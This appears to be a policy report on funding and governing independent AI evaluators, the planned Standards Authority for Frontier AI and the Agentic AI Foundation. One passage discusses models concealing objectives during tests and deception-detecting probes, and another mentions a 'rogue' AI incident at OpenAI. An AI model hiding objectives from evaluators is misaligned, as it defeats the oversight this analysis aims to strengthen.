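| California SB 813 (September 2026) | Allows a state agency to designate IVOs | No |
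| California AB 1405 (September 2026) | Requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029 | No |
| Connecticut HB 5222 (May 2026) | Sets up a pilot with up to five IVOs | No, companies volunteer |
| Illinois SB 315 (July 2026) | Requires yearly outside audits of catastrophic risk from 2028 | Yes, if it is a large frontier developer |
| Virginia HB 797 (April 2026) | Commissions a study of whether IVOs would be feasible and useful | No |

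Under SB 813, an organisation that wants to be designated an independent verification organisation (IVO) must show California's Government Operations Agency that it has expertise, independence and documented methods. It must get the designation by 2028. This could help a company that wants an evaluation find a competent evaluator, but a company that doesn't want one can ignore the law. AB 1405 places its duty on auditors rather than the companies they audit.

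Connecticut gives companies a reason to volunteer because those that pass can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases, which may help them if they are sued. This benefit also gives companies a reason to prefer a lenient evaluator, so it matters how carefully the state picks its five evaluators.

Illinois requires auditors to be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies but names no authority to approve them. A strict reading of "financially independent" could rule out any auditor that relies on the developer's fee, while a loose one might bar only auditors who own the developer's shares. If developers can choose and pay their auditors, Illinois will have made the subject-pays model compulsory, giving auditors the same incentive to please their clients that corrupted factory audits in Gujarat and credit ratings before 2008.

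Congress had passed no equivalent law by October 2026. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would require very large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by an IVO licensed by the Department of Commerce. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026), published days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, appears to describe this bill. A separate discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would also require checks twice a year. Under that draft, if an IVO found a product too dangerous to release, an attorney general could ask a court to block it, according to the Washington Examiner. None of the state laws is known to give a finding that much force. The draft would also override some state laws on AI. The White House accord that developers signed in September leaves outside audits voluntary.

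### A compulsory fund with its own administrator

Kalkar and colleagues proposed a way to make AI companies pay for outside evaluations without letting them choose the evaluator. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, whose field would grow under the plan. The scheme needs legislation. Lawmakers first decide which systems require an outside evaluation, and a designation body then decides which organisations qualify as IVOs and for what kind of work. After that, the money moves in five steps.

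1. Companies pay a compulsory evaluation fee in advance. It depends on the expected work, including how complex the system is and how much has changed since the last version, and smaller companies pay less.
2. A fund administrator collects the fees and pays the evaluators. It operates under the designation body but has separate governors, and neither companies nor IVOs have a part in running it. A public body approves its budget, and an outside auditor checks its accounts every year.
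3. IVOs bid by submitting plans that set out the question, the methods and the evidence they need. A committee, whose members serve fixed terms and stand aside when they have a conflict, first removes bids that are technically inadequate or insecure and then compares the prices of the rest. The company can object to an evaluator's documented conflict or lack of qualifications, but cannot pick a replacement.
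4. The administrator pays at milestones, such as the end of data collection, delivery of the evidence and submission of the final report. Certified evaluators must have done the work, and they must have followed the approved plan or justified any changes. They earn no more for a favourable result or for finding more failures.
5. The designation body reviews a sample of finished evaluations, some chosen at random and others because the stakes were high or someone made a credible complaint. An IVO with unsupported conclusions must redo the analysis at its own expense. Serious or repeated faults stop new assignments and can cost it its designation.

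Suppose a developer pays $1 million for the evaluation of a new agent, and the committee gives the work to an IVO that bid $900,000, payable in three equal parts. After the IVO receives the first $300,000, the developer refuses to hand over the agent's activity logs. Today, the evaluator could complain or leave. Under the scheme, it could take the refusal to an arbitration authority, whose decision would bind the developer. If the developer still withheld the logs, the IVO could report that the evidence was insufficient and collect the other $600,000, and the developer would not get a pass.

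The administrator would not see the findings, so that they could not affect payment. This protects evaluators from pressure, but it also means nobody checks whether a conclusion is right before the final payment. An evaluator who faithfully followed a poor plan would receive the full fee. The committee would have to spot the plan's weakness in the bid, or reviewers would have to find it in the report during the later quality review.

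Unlike the backchecks in Gujarat, these reviews would not routinely repeat the tests. Kalkar and colleagues would set aside a reserve for repeating evaluations, but use it only when documented risks or doubts about the evidence justified it. A reviewer who only reads an evaluator's file may miss a false result that a second test would expose. Repeating a random sample of tests would cost more but catch more of these errors.

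An IVO could not halt a release under this scheme. Kalkar and colleagues treat findings as "evidence, not verdicts" and leave the consequences to regulators, courts, insurers and buyers. This keeps unelected evaluators from deciding how much risk the public should bear. It also means the fund could work perfectly and still change nothing in a state where no regulator had the power to act.

### How Meta pays its Oversight Board

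A company could separate payment from judgement without waiting for a law, as Meta has partly done with its Oversight Board. The board hears users' appeals against Meta's decisions to remove or keep content. Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take back money it has already given. The trust initially received $130 million over six years, or about $22 million a year, and Meta adds more from time to time, most recently in 2026.

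Board members have contracts with a company owned by the trust, not with Meta. Separate trustees, who also serve fixed terms, must agree before anyone ends a member's contract early. Meta's managers therefore can't remove a member just because a ruling against Meta angers them.

The trust protects individual board members better than the board itself. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the trust depends wholly on Meta for new money. Members can risk annoying the company in the first year of a six-year grant, but by the sixth they know that Meta is deciding whether to renew it. A compulsory fund avoids this problem because the companies must keep paying whatever the evaluators find, and no single company supplies all the money.

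A developer could still learn from the arrangement. If Anthropic or OpenAI put six years of fees into an irrevocable trust and let its trustees hire the embedded evaluators, the company could no longer dismiss the evaluators after one bad report. It could still restrict what they saw, which matters more for an AI evaluator than for a board that reviews posts.

### Would the scheme work?

Cost is the weakest objection for frontier developers. The $71 million that METR raised in six months equals about 0.4% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. But evaluations are expensive. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used $400,000 of tokens, or more than $22,000 per investigator per day. A small company that adapts someone else's model for schools could not afford much of that. The sliding scale helps, but larger companies would then subsidise the evaluation of smaller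 ones, and they would probably fight the law for that reason.

The shortage of skilled people is more serious. METR's website lists 25 technical staff, including Greenblatt, who also works for Redwood. A committee assigning another investigation like August's might find only two or three teams able to do it, and conflict rules could exclude one of them. Kalkar and colleagues cite a worry that evaluators and company staff share so many friends and ideas that they form a "monoculture". Random assignment would not solve that problem, because every evaluator in the pool might overlook the same danger.

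The scheme would spend part of its money on training and new entrants, which could help over several years. Barnes has complained that developers' very high pay makes it hard for METR to recruit. A compulsory fund could at least offer better salaries. Illinois has less time, since its first audits are due in 2028.

Developers have a fair argument for secrecy, because an evaluator that holds passwords to several companies' unreleased models is an attractive target. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a key for using AI models from a METR researcher's personal machine. METR (2026) reports that it revoked the researcher's access, told the AI company concerned, and found no damage beyond that one key, which gave access only to public models. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes two precautions. Only the researchers directly involved know about work on a non-public model,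 and they refer to it by a codename.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that the designation body check evaluators' security, keep sensitive material in controlled computing environments, and punish leaks with loss of designation and legal penalties. The company and the designation body would get the full report, while the public would get a formal statement of what the IVO tested, the overall result and its limits. Outsiders might learn much less from that statement than from the 91 pages that METR and Redwood published under OpenAI's terms. It would be better to publish the full report by default and make the company persuade the arbitration authority to withhold particular passages.

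Evaluators' methods may not support the conclusions that a law demands. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) explain in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model concealing an objective during a test produces the same record as a model without one, so passing the test can't show that the objective is absent. Tests of behaviour can show that a model has a dangerous ability, or how often it treats groups of people differently, but more of the same tests will not rule out a hidden objective.

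Probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity, may help evaluators detect deception. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. But if 100 responses in 100,000 were deceptive, a probe that caught 97 of them would also flag 999 honest ones. Evaluators would have to check 1,096 alarms, of which only about 9% would be real. Outside evaluators also seldom get the access to a model's internals that probes need.

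Kalkar and colleagues accept much of this. They would separate the questions evaluators can already answer from those they have no reliable method for, and add duties as the science improves. They would also let an IVO report that the evidence is insufficient. Such a report is honest, but legislators and customers will be tempted to treat "no fault found" as "safe", especially when a state has designated the evaluator.

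Leading developers release a new model about every two months on average, and Kalkar and colleagues propose limiting each finding to one version of a model in one use. A yearly audit in Illinois could therefore fall five or six models behind. The auditor could get around this by examining the developer's decision-making as well as its latest model, but a developer can follow a sound procedure and still release a dangerous model.

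### When an evaluator passes an unsafe system

Suppose an IVO misreads a test and passes an AI agent for use in hospitals, and the agent then leaks patients' records. The patients could sue the developer or the hospital. Suing the IVO would be harder because its contract is with the fund, so the patients would have to argue that it owed them a duty of care. American courts reached different conclusions on that question in similar claims against the blood banks' association.

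Official designation could help either side in a negligence suit against an IVO. It encourages the public to rely on the IVO, but it also makes the IVO look more like a regulator. The dissenting judge in New Jersey saw that resemblance as a reason for protection from negligence claims.

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. There is a reasonable case for this. A nonprofit with a few dozen staff could not pay for the damage from a disaster involving a model with hundreds of millions of users, and the fear of being sued could drive competent evaluators out of a field that has too few. It might also lead those who stayed to write vague reports that never clearly pass anything.

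Immunity would leave the designation body to discipline careless evaluators. The penalties that Kalkar and colleagues propose (redoing the work, losing new assignments and losing the designation) would hurt a bad IVO but would not compensate the patients. For compensation, the patients would have to win against the developer, which could show the court that an official evaluator had passed its agent. In Connecticut, the law would give that evidence extra weight.

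Under the current federal draft, the patients could sue an evaluator for lying about the test but not for misreading it. Legislators could shield evaluators without weakening victims' claims if they also specified that passing an evaluation does not reduce the developer's liability. The developer knows the system best and profits from it, and Kalkar and colleagues think it should also pay for the evaluation for the same reasons. The fund could buy insurance for the independent verification organizations (IVOs) so that victims of their gross carelessness could claim compensation.

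## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The compulsory evaluation fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose needs a law that Congress has not passed. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning an industry body that they could set up without a new law. The body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would write common safety standards for the most capable models. It is modeled on FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA can expel a broker from the business, and it answers to a federal agency. The AI companies have announced no comparable power or oversight for the Authority, and as of early December 2026 they do not appear to have launched it.

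### What the companies have confirmed

Very little of the plan is public. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who in July called for an American organisation to test the most powerful systems before release. He wrote that it would need substantial funding, which would "likely mostly come from industry", to pay for skilled staff and computing power. Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August. He still chairs Google DeepMind and plans to spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

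In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) asked developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The three companies had already been discussing a standards body, according to unnamed sources in The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*.

Nearly everything else comes from *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, a 24 September report in The Information that also relied on unnamed sources. Stan (2026) repeated its main points in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* and said her publication had not verified them. The companies hoped to launch the Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

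*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of the report, lists four planned tasks. The Authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out how developers should carry out their existing promises, and accredit independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should also test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but part of the group doubted that the Center had enough resources.

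Membership was undecided too. The group expected to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first assessments, and to include them if their models reached a capability threshold that the Authority would set.

The people under discussion for chief executive or chair included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano. Some of those named had not heard from the group. Barnes and Christiano would bring technical knowledge, but METR might need accreditation from the body she would be advising, and Christiano already sits on the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee.

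The Authority's legal form, fees, voting rules and penalties are all still unknown.

The companies initially wanted a body with federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order, which stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李. Stan says it failed because it lacked support within the administration, and both explanations could be true. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it took further action.

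Since September the companies have signed up to other voluntary standards. In November, Anthropic, OpenAI and eight other AI companies joined six governments in signing the "Paris call for AI safety and security", according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The signatories promised to develop and follow common technical standards. Google, one of the Authority's three planners, did not sign. On 4 December, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic sent executives to Buckingham Palace for the launch of the Dumfries House Principles. According to The National, the principles are not meant to shape future regulation.

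### How FINRA controls brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit corporation that oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms. Its legal basis is a 1938 federal law that lets associations of brokers police their members under the supervision of the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to join FINRA, so expulsion normally ends a firm's business.

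Members fund FINRA through fees based on their revenue, staff and trading. Governors from outside the industry outnumber those from inside it. Small firms elect three governors, the same number as large firms. FINRA's examiners can demand a member's records and suspend people who withhold them. In 2021 FINRA imposed its largest penalty up to then, fining the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordering it to pay customers about $12.6 million.

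A firm that disagrees with a penalty can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. The SEC also inspects FINRA, must approve most changes to its rules, and can add a rule over FINRA's objections. This last power matters most for costly rules, because brokers who persuaded FINRA's board to drop one would still have to persuade the SEC.

Even with these powers, FINRA has a mixed record. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found new ones in the industry within a year.

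A voluntary AI body could write rules that give it fees, examiners and outside directors like FINRA's, but only government could make membership compulsory or provide supervision like the SEC's. Without compulsory membership, the body would also find it hard to collect fines from a company that would rather leave than pay.

### Peer inspection at nuclear plants

Some industries have policed themselves through organizations that no law required companies to join. American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined.

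INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team includes engineers on loan from other companies and spends about two weeks watching how people run the plant. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public but presents them to the industry's chief executives at their annual meeting, so the head of a badly rated plant has to meet with colleagues who know the rating.

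Those colleagues have a financial reason to care. After an accident at one reactor, federal law can require the owner of every other reactor to pay more than $100 million towards the damages. The companies also own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Joseph Rees's book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), is named for this shared exposure.

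American reactors became much more reliable after 1979. The average reactor shut down automatically about seven times in 1980 and less than once a year by the end of the 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much because every operator joined, leaving no comparison group. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Changes in ownership helped later. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) found that reactors' operating performance rose by about 10% with deregulation and consolidation.

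The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is better evidence of the regulator's role. Rees describes how INPO criticised the plant for years while its owner, Philadelphia Electric, changed little. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a severe criticism of its management, and the top executives soon left. INPO had found the problem first, but peer pressure worked only after the NRC's shutdown had made the problem extremely expensive.

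Two inspectors could both miss a fault. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, acid corroded the reactor's steel lid for years despite inspections by both INPO and the NRC. When workers discovered the damage in 2002, the acid had eaten a large hole in the lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

Secrecy probably makes operators more candid with INPO, but it prevents outsiders from checking INPO's judgement. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold INPO reports that a public interest group had requested.

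AI developers share some of the nuclear industry's exposure to one another's accidents. Amodei argued that every frontier company should act as if the attack on Hugging Face had happened to it. But AI developers have no common insurer or law that makes each pay for the others' accidents. They also compete much more directly than electricity companies did in the 1980s. Most of those companies had local monopolies, so they could help a distant company improve how it ran its reactor without losing customers, whereas an AI developer that shared a training method could lose its lead.

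| | FINRA | INPO | Planned AI Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers who deal with the public | Voluntary, but every operator belongs | Undecided |
| Funding | Members' fees | Members' dues | Probably industry, no fees published |
| Directors | More from outside the industry than inside | Mostly industry executives | Unknown |
| Pressure on members | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Ratings, colleagues' opinion, insurance costs | Unknown |
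| Public regulator | SEC | NRC | None with similar powers |

### The White House accord

Five days after The Information's report, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers each company's internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but no one can enforce it in court.

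An external auditor would normally check whether a company follows its own controls and report any failures. A board committee could question managers about the report and, if the board had given it the authority, order them to delay a release. The accord cannot give the auditor or the committee power over a company that refuses to cooperate. If a company ignored its auditor, the auditor could resign or complain, and the White House could criticise the company in public.

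Meta and Nvidia signed the accord although their chief executives had opposed the public-private body that the three developers first wanted. Companies accept a promise more readily when breaking it has no legal consequences. The accord could still become useful if the Authority accredited auditors, since any of the six companies that chose an unaccredited one would then have to explain why.

### What Amodei and OpenAI's leaders asked for in November

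On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) asked for much more than the accord. It proposed that Congress pass a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and a way to pace development at the frontier.

Under the testing requirement, government agencies or licensed third parties would test models and could block any that posed an unacceptable risk, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Regulators could also block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds if their safeguards were inadequate. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it and before using it internally, and publicly report serious incidents, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in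 AI Development* (2026).

The speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop its successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day trial version and has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The shorter wait suggests that Amodei doesn't think his company can wait the full 60 days alone. He called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

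Amodei also wrote that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". Mowshowitz quotes this passage in his blog post *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and agrees with it. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. He also argues that a company that obeys the law should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness.

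A few hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with limits that could rise as safety methods improve, and requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They wrote that OpenAI had been making important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. They did not mention the Authority or ask Congress for a particular law. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that they also did not say who would verify compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

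OpenAI wants to base the thresholds largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next token a geometric average probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and lower is better. But developers divide text into tokens differently, so comparing models by perplexity per token can mislead. Suppose one model has a perplexity of 8 with tokens averaging four characters, and another has a perplexity of 10 with tokens averaging five. The second predicts text better, because its perplexity per character is about 1.58 (the fifth root of 10), compared with about 1.68 (the fourth root of 8) for the first.

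A standards body could fix this by specifying the text and counting by character, but other problems would remain. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, and outsiders can't verify the company's published figures because they come from its internal code, according to Diario TI. If OpenAI helped to found the Authority, it would also vote on whether to adopt its own measure.

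Congress may become more receptive in January, when Democrats take control of both houses. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks they could pass a bill but might meet resistance from the White House. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic.

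### Rules written by the largest companies

In September, Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs rules but objected to who would write them, according to The Straits Times. Cohere later signed the Paris call, which suggests that his position was sincere.

Regulatory capture usually means that an industry gains control of the agency meant to regulate it. The Authority's members would have that control from the start, because they would own it. They could choose weak rules that all of them already meet, or strict ones that only they can afford. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year. If compliance cost each developer $20 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.03% of its revenue on it, while a developer with revenue of $200 million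 would spend 10%.

The main reply is that a small developer would have no obligations until its models became dangerous enough to need checking. This works if the threshold measures danger well, but it doesn't help developers of open models, who publish their models for anyone to copy. A rule that developers must be able to withdraw a faulty model would exclude all of them, since nobody can recall the copies. Such a rule might be right for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but it would also remove the founders' cheapest competitors, so people would have reason to doubt the founders' evidence even when it was good.

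Outsiders could judge the threshold more easily if the founders did not set it alone. The Authority could reserve seats for small developers and companies that use AI, as FINRA does for small firms. If it classed a model as dangerous, it could also let the developer appeal to experts with no ties to any member. Neither measure would slow the founders down much.

Defenders of the plan can also argue that a flawed standard is better than none while Congress is divided. But according to 李, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' existing association, told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new organisations to respond to public worry without solving the problem. The Authority would need at least one duty that the Forum lacks, such as publishing the names of members that fail an audit.

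### What antitrust law allows rivals to agree

American antitrust law forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Developers could probably share incident reports and adopt a common test without much legal risk, as long as each still decided for itself what to sell and when. An agreement to stop training for three months, or not to exceed a certain capability, would be much riskier because it would look like an agreement to restrict output.

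A safety justification might not protect a joint pause on training from an antitrust challenge. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was harmful. Supporters of a joint pause make a similar argument, that competition makes developers move too fast.

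Antitrust law also limits how members may use a standards body against a rival. In 1980, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring learned that a fire-safety association might approve plastic ones. They recruited about 230 new members and paid for them to attend the association's annual meeting, which rejected the plastic pipes by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988) that the steel makers could be liable, even though their recruits had followed the association's rules. An AI developer that the Authority shut out could make a similar claim if it could show that the members voted for commercial reasons.

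A 2004 law gives some antitrust protection to standards bodies that are open and balanced and offer appeals. If they notify the government, a plaintiff who wins a suit against them can recover only actual damages rather than triple damages. But the law doesn't protect the companies that take part in these bodies, and a closed group of three developers might not qualify.

FINRA faces fewer of these problems because the SEC approves its rules, and courts have often held that such supervision displaces antitrust law. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. He suggested limited antitrust exemptions for cooperation on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. An exemption that applied only to rules approved by a public agency would make it harder for the companies to use safety as cover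 for a cartel. Without an exemption, the Authority would face more legal risk the more its rules slowed companies down.

### Punishing a member

Even FINRA's largest fines would barely affect a leading AI developer. Anthropic took in $57 million, the amount FINRA fined Robinhood, in less than eight hours during the third quarter of 2026. Expulsion would hurt more if membership provided something valuable. An expelled broker loses its business, and an expelled nuclear operator loses its insurance. An expelled AI developer would lose only its reputation, unless insurers, cloud providers or government buyers dealt only with members.

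Private buyers could set such conditions without a new law, but each would have to do so independently. If the Authority's members organised a boycott of an expelled rival, they would face another antitrust claim. An insurer acting alone is in a better position because it has its own money at stake and can decide that an unaudited model is a bad risk.

The Authority would also have to detect violations. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could write requirements for risk reports that an unwilling developer couldn't get around. He notes that Anthropic already keeps one safety framework to satisfy California law and another for its own use. Unlike an auditor who receives only documents, inspectors inside a company could compare its reports with what its staff do, as INPO's teams do at nuclear plants.

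Australia plans to have a public regulator instead. In November its government announced that it would legislate compulsory protections for frontier AI, including independent evaluation and rapid incident reporting, and propose a new regulator with "significant penalties", according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The government had not yet published a draft law or said which companies the law would cover.

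### Who could overrule the members?

Suppose the Authority has five members, and its scientists find strong evidence that developers should wait 60 days before using a new model to build the next one. Each member expects the rule to cost it $2 billion. If passing a rule takes four of the members' five votes, any two members can block it.

Outside directors' control over a voluntary body is limited by how much its members would lose by leaving. On a board with six outsiders and five company representatives, the outsiders could adopt the rule even if every company voted against it. But two of the companies could then resign, and the other three would be held back by the rule while their rivals moved ahead. Those three would soon have a strong reason to resign as well.

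OpenAI's safety committee or the directors chosen by Anthropic's Trust could make their own company follow the rule, but not a competitor. Illinois will require audits from 2028, though an audit would not by itself impose a waiting period.

In June 2026 the federal government showed that it can stop a company when it effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models off the market by subjecting them to export controls. It allowed them back after Anthropic had strengthened their security (Fortune, 2026). Export controls are a crude substitute for the SEC's power over FINRA, because they can keep a finished model from customers but are poorly suited to making every developer wait between models. The government also kept secret the voluntary framework it had prepared for evaluating models, so outsiders could not check its technical judgement. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations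 wrote in a post quoted by Fortune that the country can't have "secret, voluntary rules" for such a technology.

Amodei's proposed law would fill most of this gap, because an agency could block a model regardless of what the Authority's members had decided. But it would also make safety depend on who ran the agency. The SEC must approve FINRA's rules, and an AI agency with the same power could reject a strict rule that every member supported. That is a serious risk under a president who has dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes". Congress could reduce this risk by letting the agency strengthen the Authority's rules but requiring it to publish technical reasons before weakening them.

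The members could make themselves easier to overrule without waiting for Congress. They could agree to publish every recommendation from their scientists within 30 days, with the evidence and each member's vote and reasons, withholding only details that would help an attacker. A company that rejected the 60-day wait because of the $2 billion would then have to say so, or give a technical reason that other researchers could test. Insurers, state attorneys general and a future regulator would have the finding when they decided how to respond.

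## Separate boards for money and code at the Agentic AI Foundation

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the three companies planning the Standards Authority, already help run the Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after free software that rival companies use to build AI agents. Member companies fund the foundation and control its budget, but they have no vote on changes to its best-known project, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A small group of engineers decides on those changes, and at least half of these engineers work for the companies with the most expensive memberships.

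### How far a flaw can spread

MCP is a set of rules for connecting AI agents to tools and data. A developer can let agents read a calendar or search a database by building an MCP server for it, and any agent that follows the rules can then connect. Anthropic released the protocol in 2024. By December 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Claude had adopted it, and developers had built more than 10,000 servers, according to SD Times.

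A mistake in one server affects only the people who use it. Many developers build their servers with ready-made code from the MCP project, and a mistake there can affect every product that includes it. A mistake in the specification is worse because it affects every product that follows the specification correctly.

Agents often act with their users' permissions, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in this layer of software may be able to read someone's email or spend their money. Companies also use the software to limit what agents can do and to record what they have done, so a flaw could weaken the safeguards against an agent that misbehaves without any attacker. Fixing the flaw would limit the damage an untrustworthy model could do, though it wouldn't make the model itself safer to trust.

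### What the members pay for

The Linux Foundation, an American nonprofit that hosts many widely used open-source projects, announced the Agentic AI Foundation on 9 December 2025. Anthropic contributed MCP, the payments company Block contributed an agent called goose, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for instructions to coding agents (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). The Agentic AI Foundation has since added A2A, a protocol that Google created for communication between agents, as well as agentgateway and Agent Router, two programs that route agents' traffic.

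The Agentic AI Foundation is legally a directed fund of the Linux Foundation, according to OpenAI. Under the Linux Foundation's agreement for a sister fund, *The Confidential Computing Consortium Fund Directed Fund Participation Agreement*, that fund's purpose is to "raise, budget and spend funds" in support of technical projects. The money supports shared software, whereas the AI Safety Fund's money goes to research grants.

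The table below shows the Agentic AI Foundation's current fees. The lower price in each row is for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation, which every paying member has to join.

| Membership | Yearly fee | Seats on the governing board |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 or $370,000 | One each, with a limit of eight members |
| Gold | $200,000 or $220,000 | One elected seat, shared by all Gold members |
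| Silver | $5,000 to $95,000, depending on number of employees | None |
| Associate (approved nonprofits, universities and government bodies) | Free | None |

The eight Platinum members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to DBTA's *The Linux Foundation Announces the Formation of the Agentic AI Foundation*. All eight places are taken. The Foundation had 247 members in total by August 2026, when Alibaba, Visa and Wells Fargo joined as Gold members (Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026)).

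At the lower price, the Platinum members together pay $2.8 million a year for eight seats. Eighteen other companies became Gold members in February (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Those 18 and the three that joined in August would together pay $4.2 million, but they share a single seat with the earlier Gold members. The Gold members' larger total has not given them more control, because seats depend on the size of each company's fee.

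When the Foundation was announced, Melvin Carvalho, a contributor to a web standards mailing list, called this "a pay for access model". Cornejo (2025), in *Re: Agentic AI Foundation*, replied that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) and the Eclipse Foundation also charge fees, mostly to pay their staff. That is a fair defence of charging fees, but it is less convincing as a defence of selling board seats, because W3C gives each member one vote whatever it pays. Eclipse, however, does reserve board seats for its highest-paying members.

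### Who controls the budget and who controls the code

The governing board sets the Agentic AI Foundation's strategy. The Foundation's *Members* page has described Platinum membership as giving influence over the "strategic direction, budget, and approval of new technical projects". The board's chair, David Nalley, works for Amazon Web Services.

The board also appointed a technical committee. Each Platinum member has one representative on it (Nalley, 2026, *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*). Anthropic holds the chair and Microsoft is co-chair, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The committee sets the requirements for new projects and reviews applications. Under the foundation's application rules, a project needs votes from more than half of the committee's eight members, and then the governing board's final approval. Anyone can watch the committee's meetings.

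The same eight companies fill the technical committee and nearly all of the board, so the committee is less separate from the money than its name suggests. But both bodies are separate from the maintainers, the engineers who accept or reject changes to each project.

Under the Model Context Protocol's governance rules, no company has a reserved seat among the maintainers, and people keep their roles if they change employers. An early governance proposal said that tying roles to individuals would help to "prevent capture by any single organization". Ordinary maintainers look after particular parts of the project. Core maintainers vote on changes to the specification and can overrule ordinary maintainers by majority vote. The two lead maintainers, who are also core maintainers, can veto any decision and appoint or remove the other core maintainers.

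The Model Context Protocol's rules require new contributors to work regularly on the project for two to three months before they can become members, and for at least six more months before they can become maintainers. Existing members or maintainers must sponsor them at each step. Maintainers must also put the project's interests above those of any employer.

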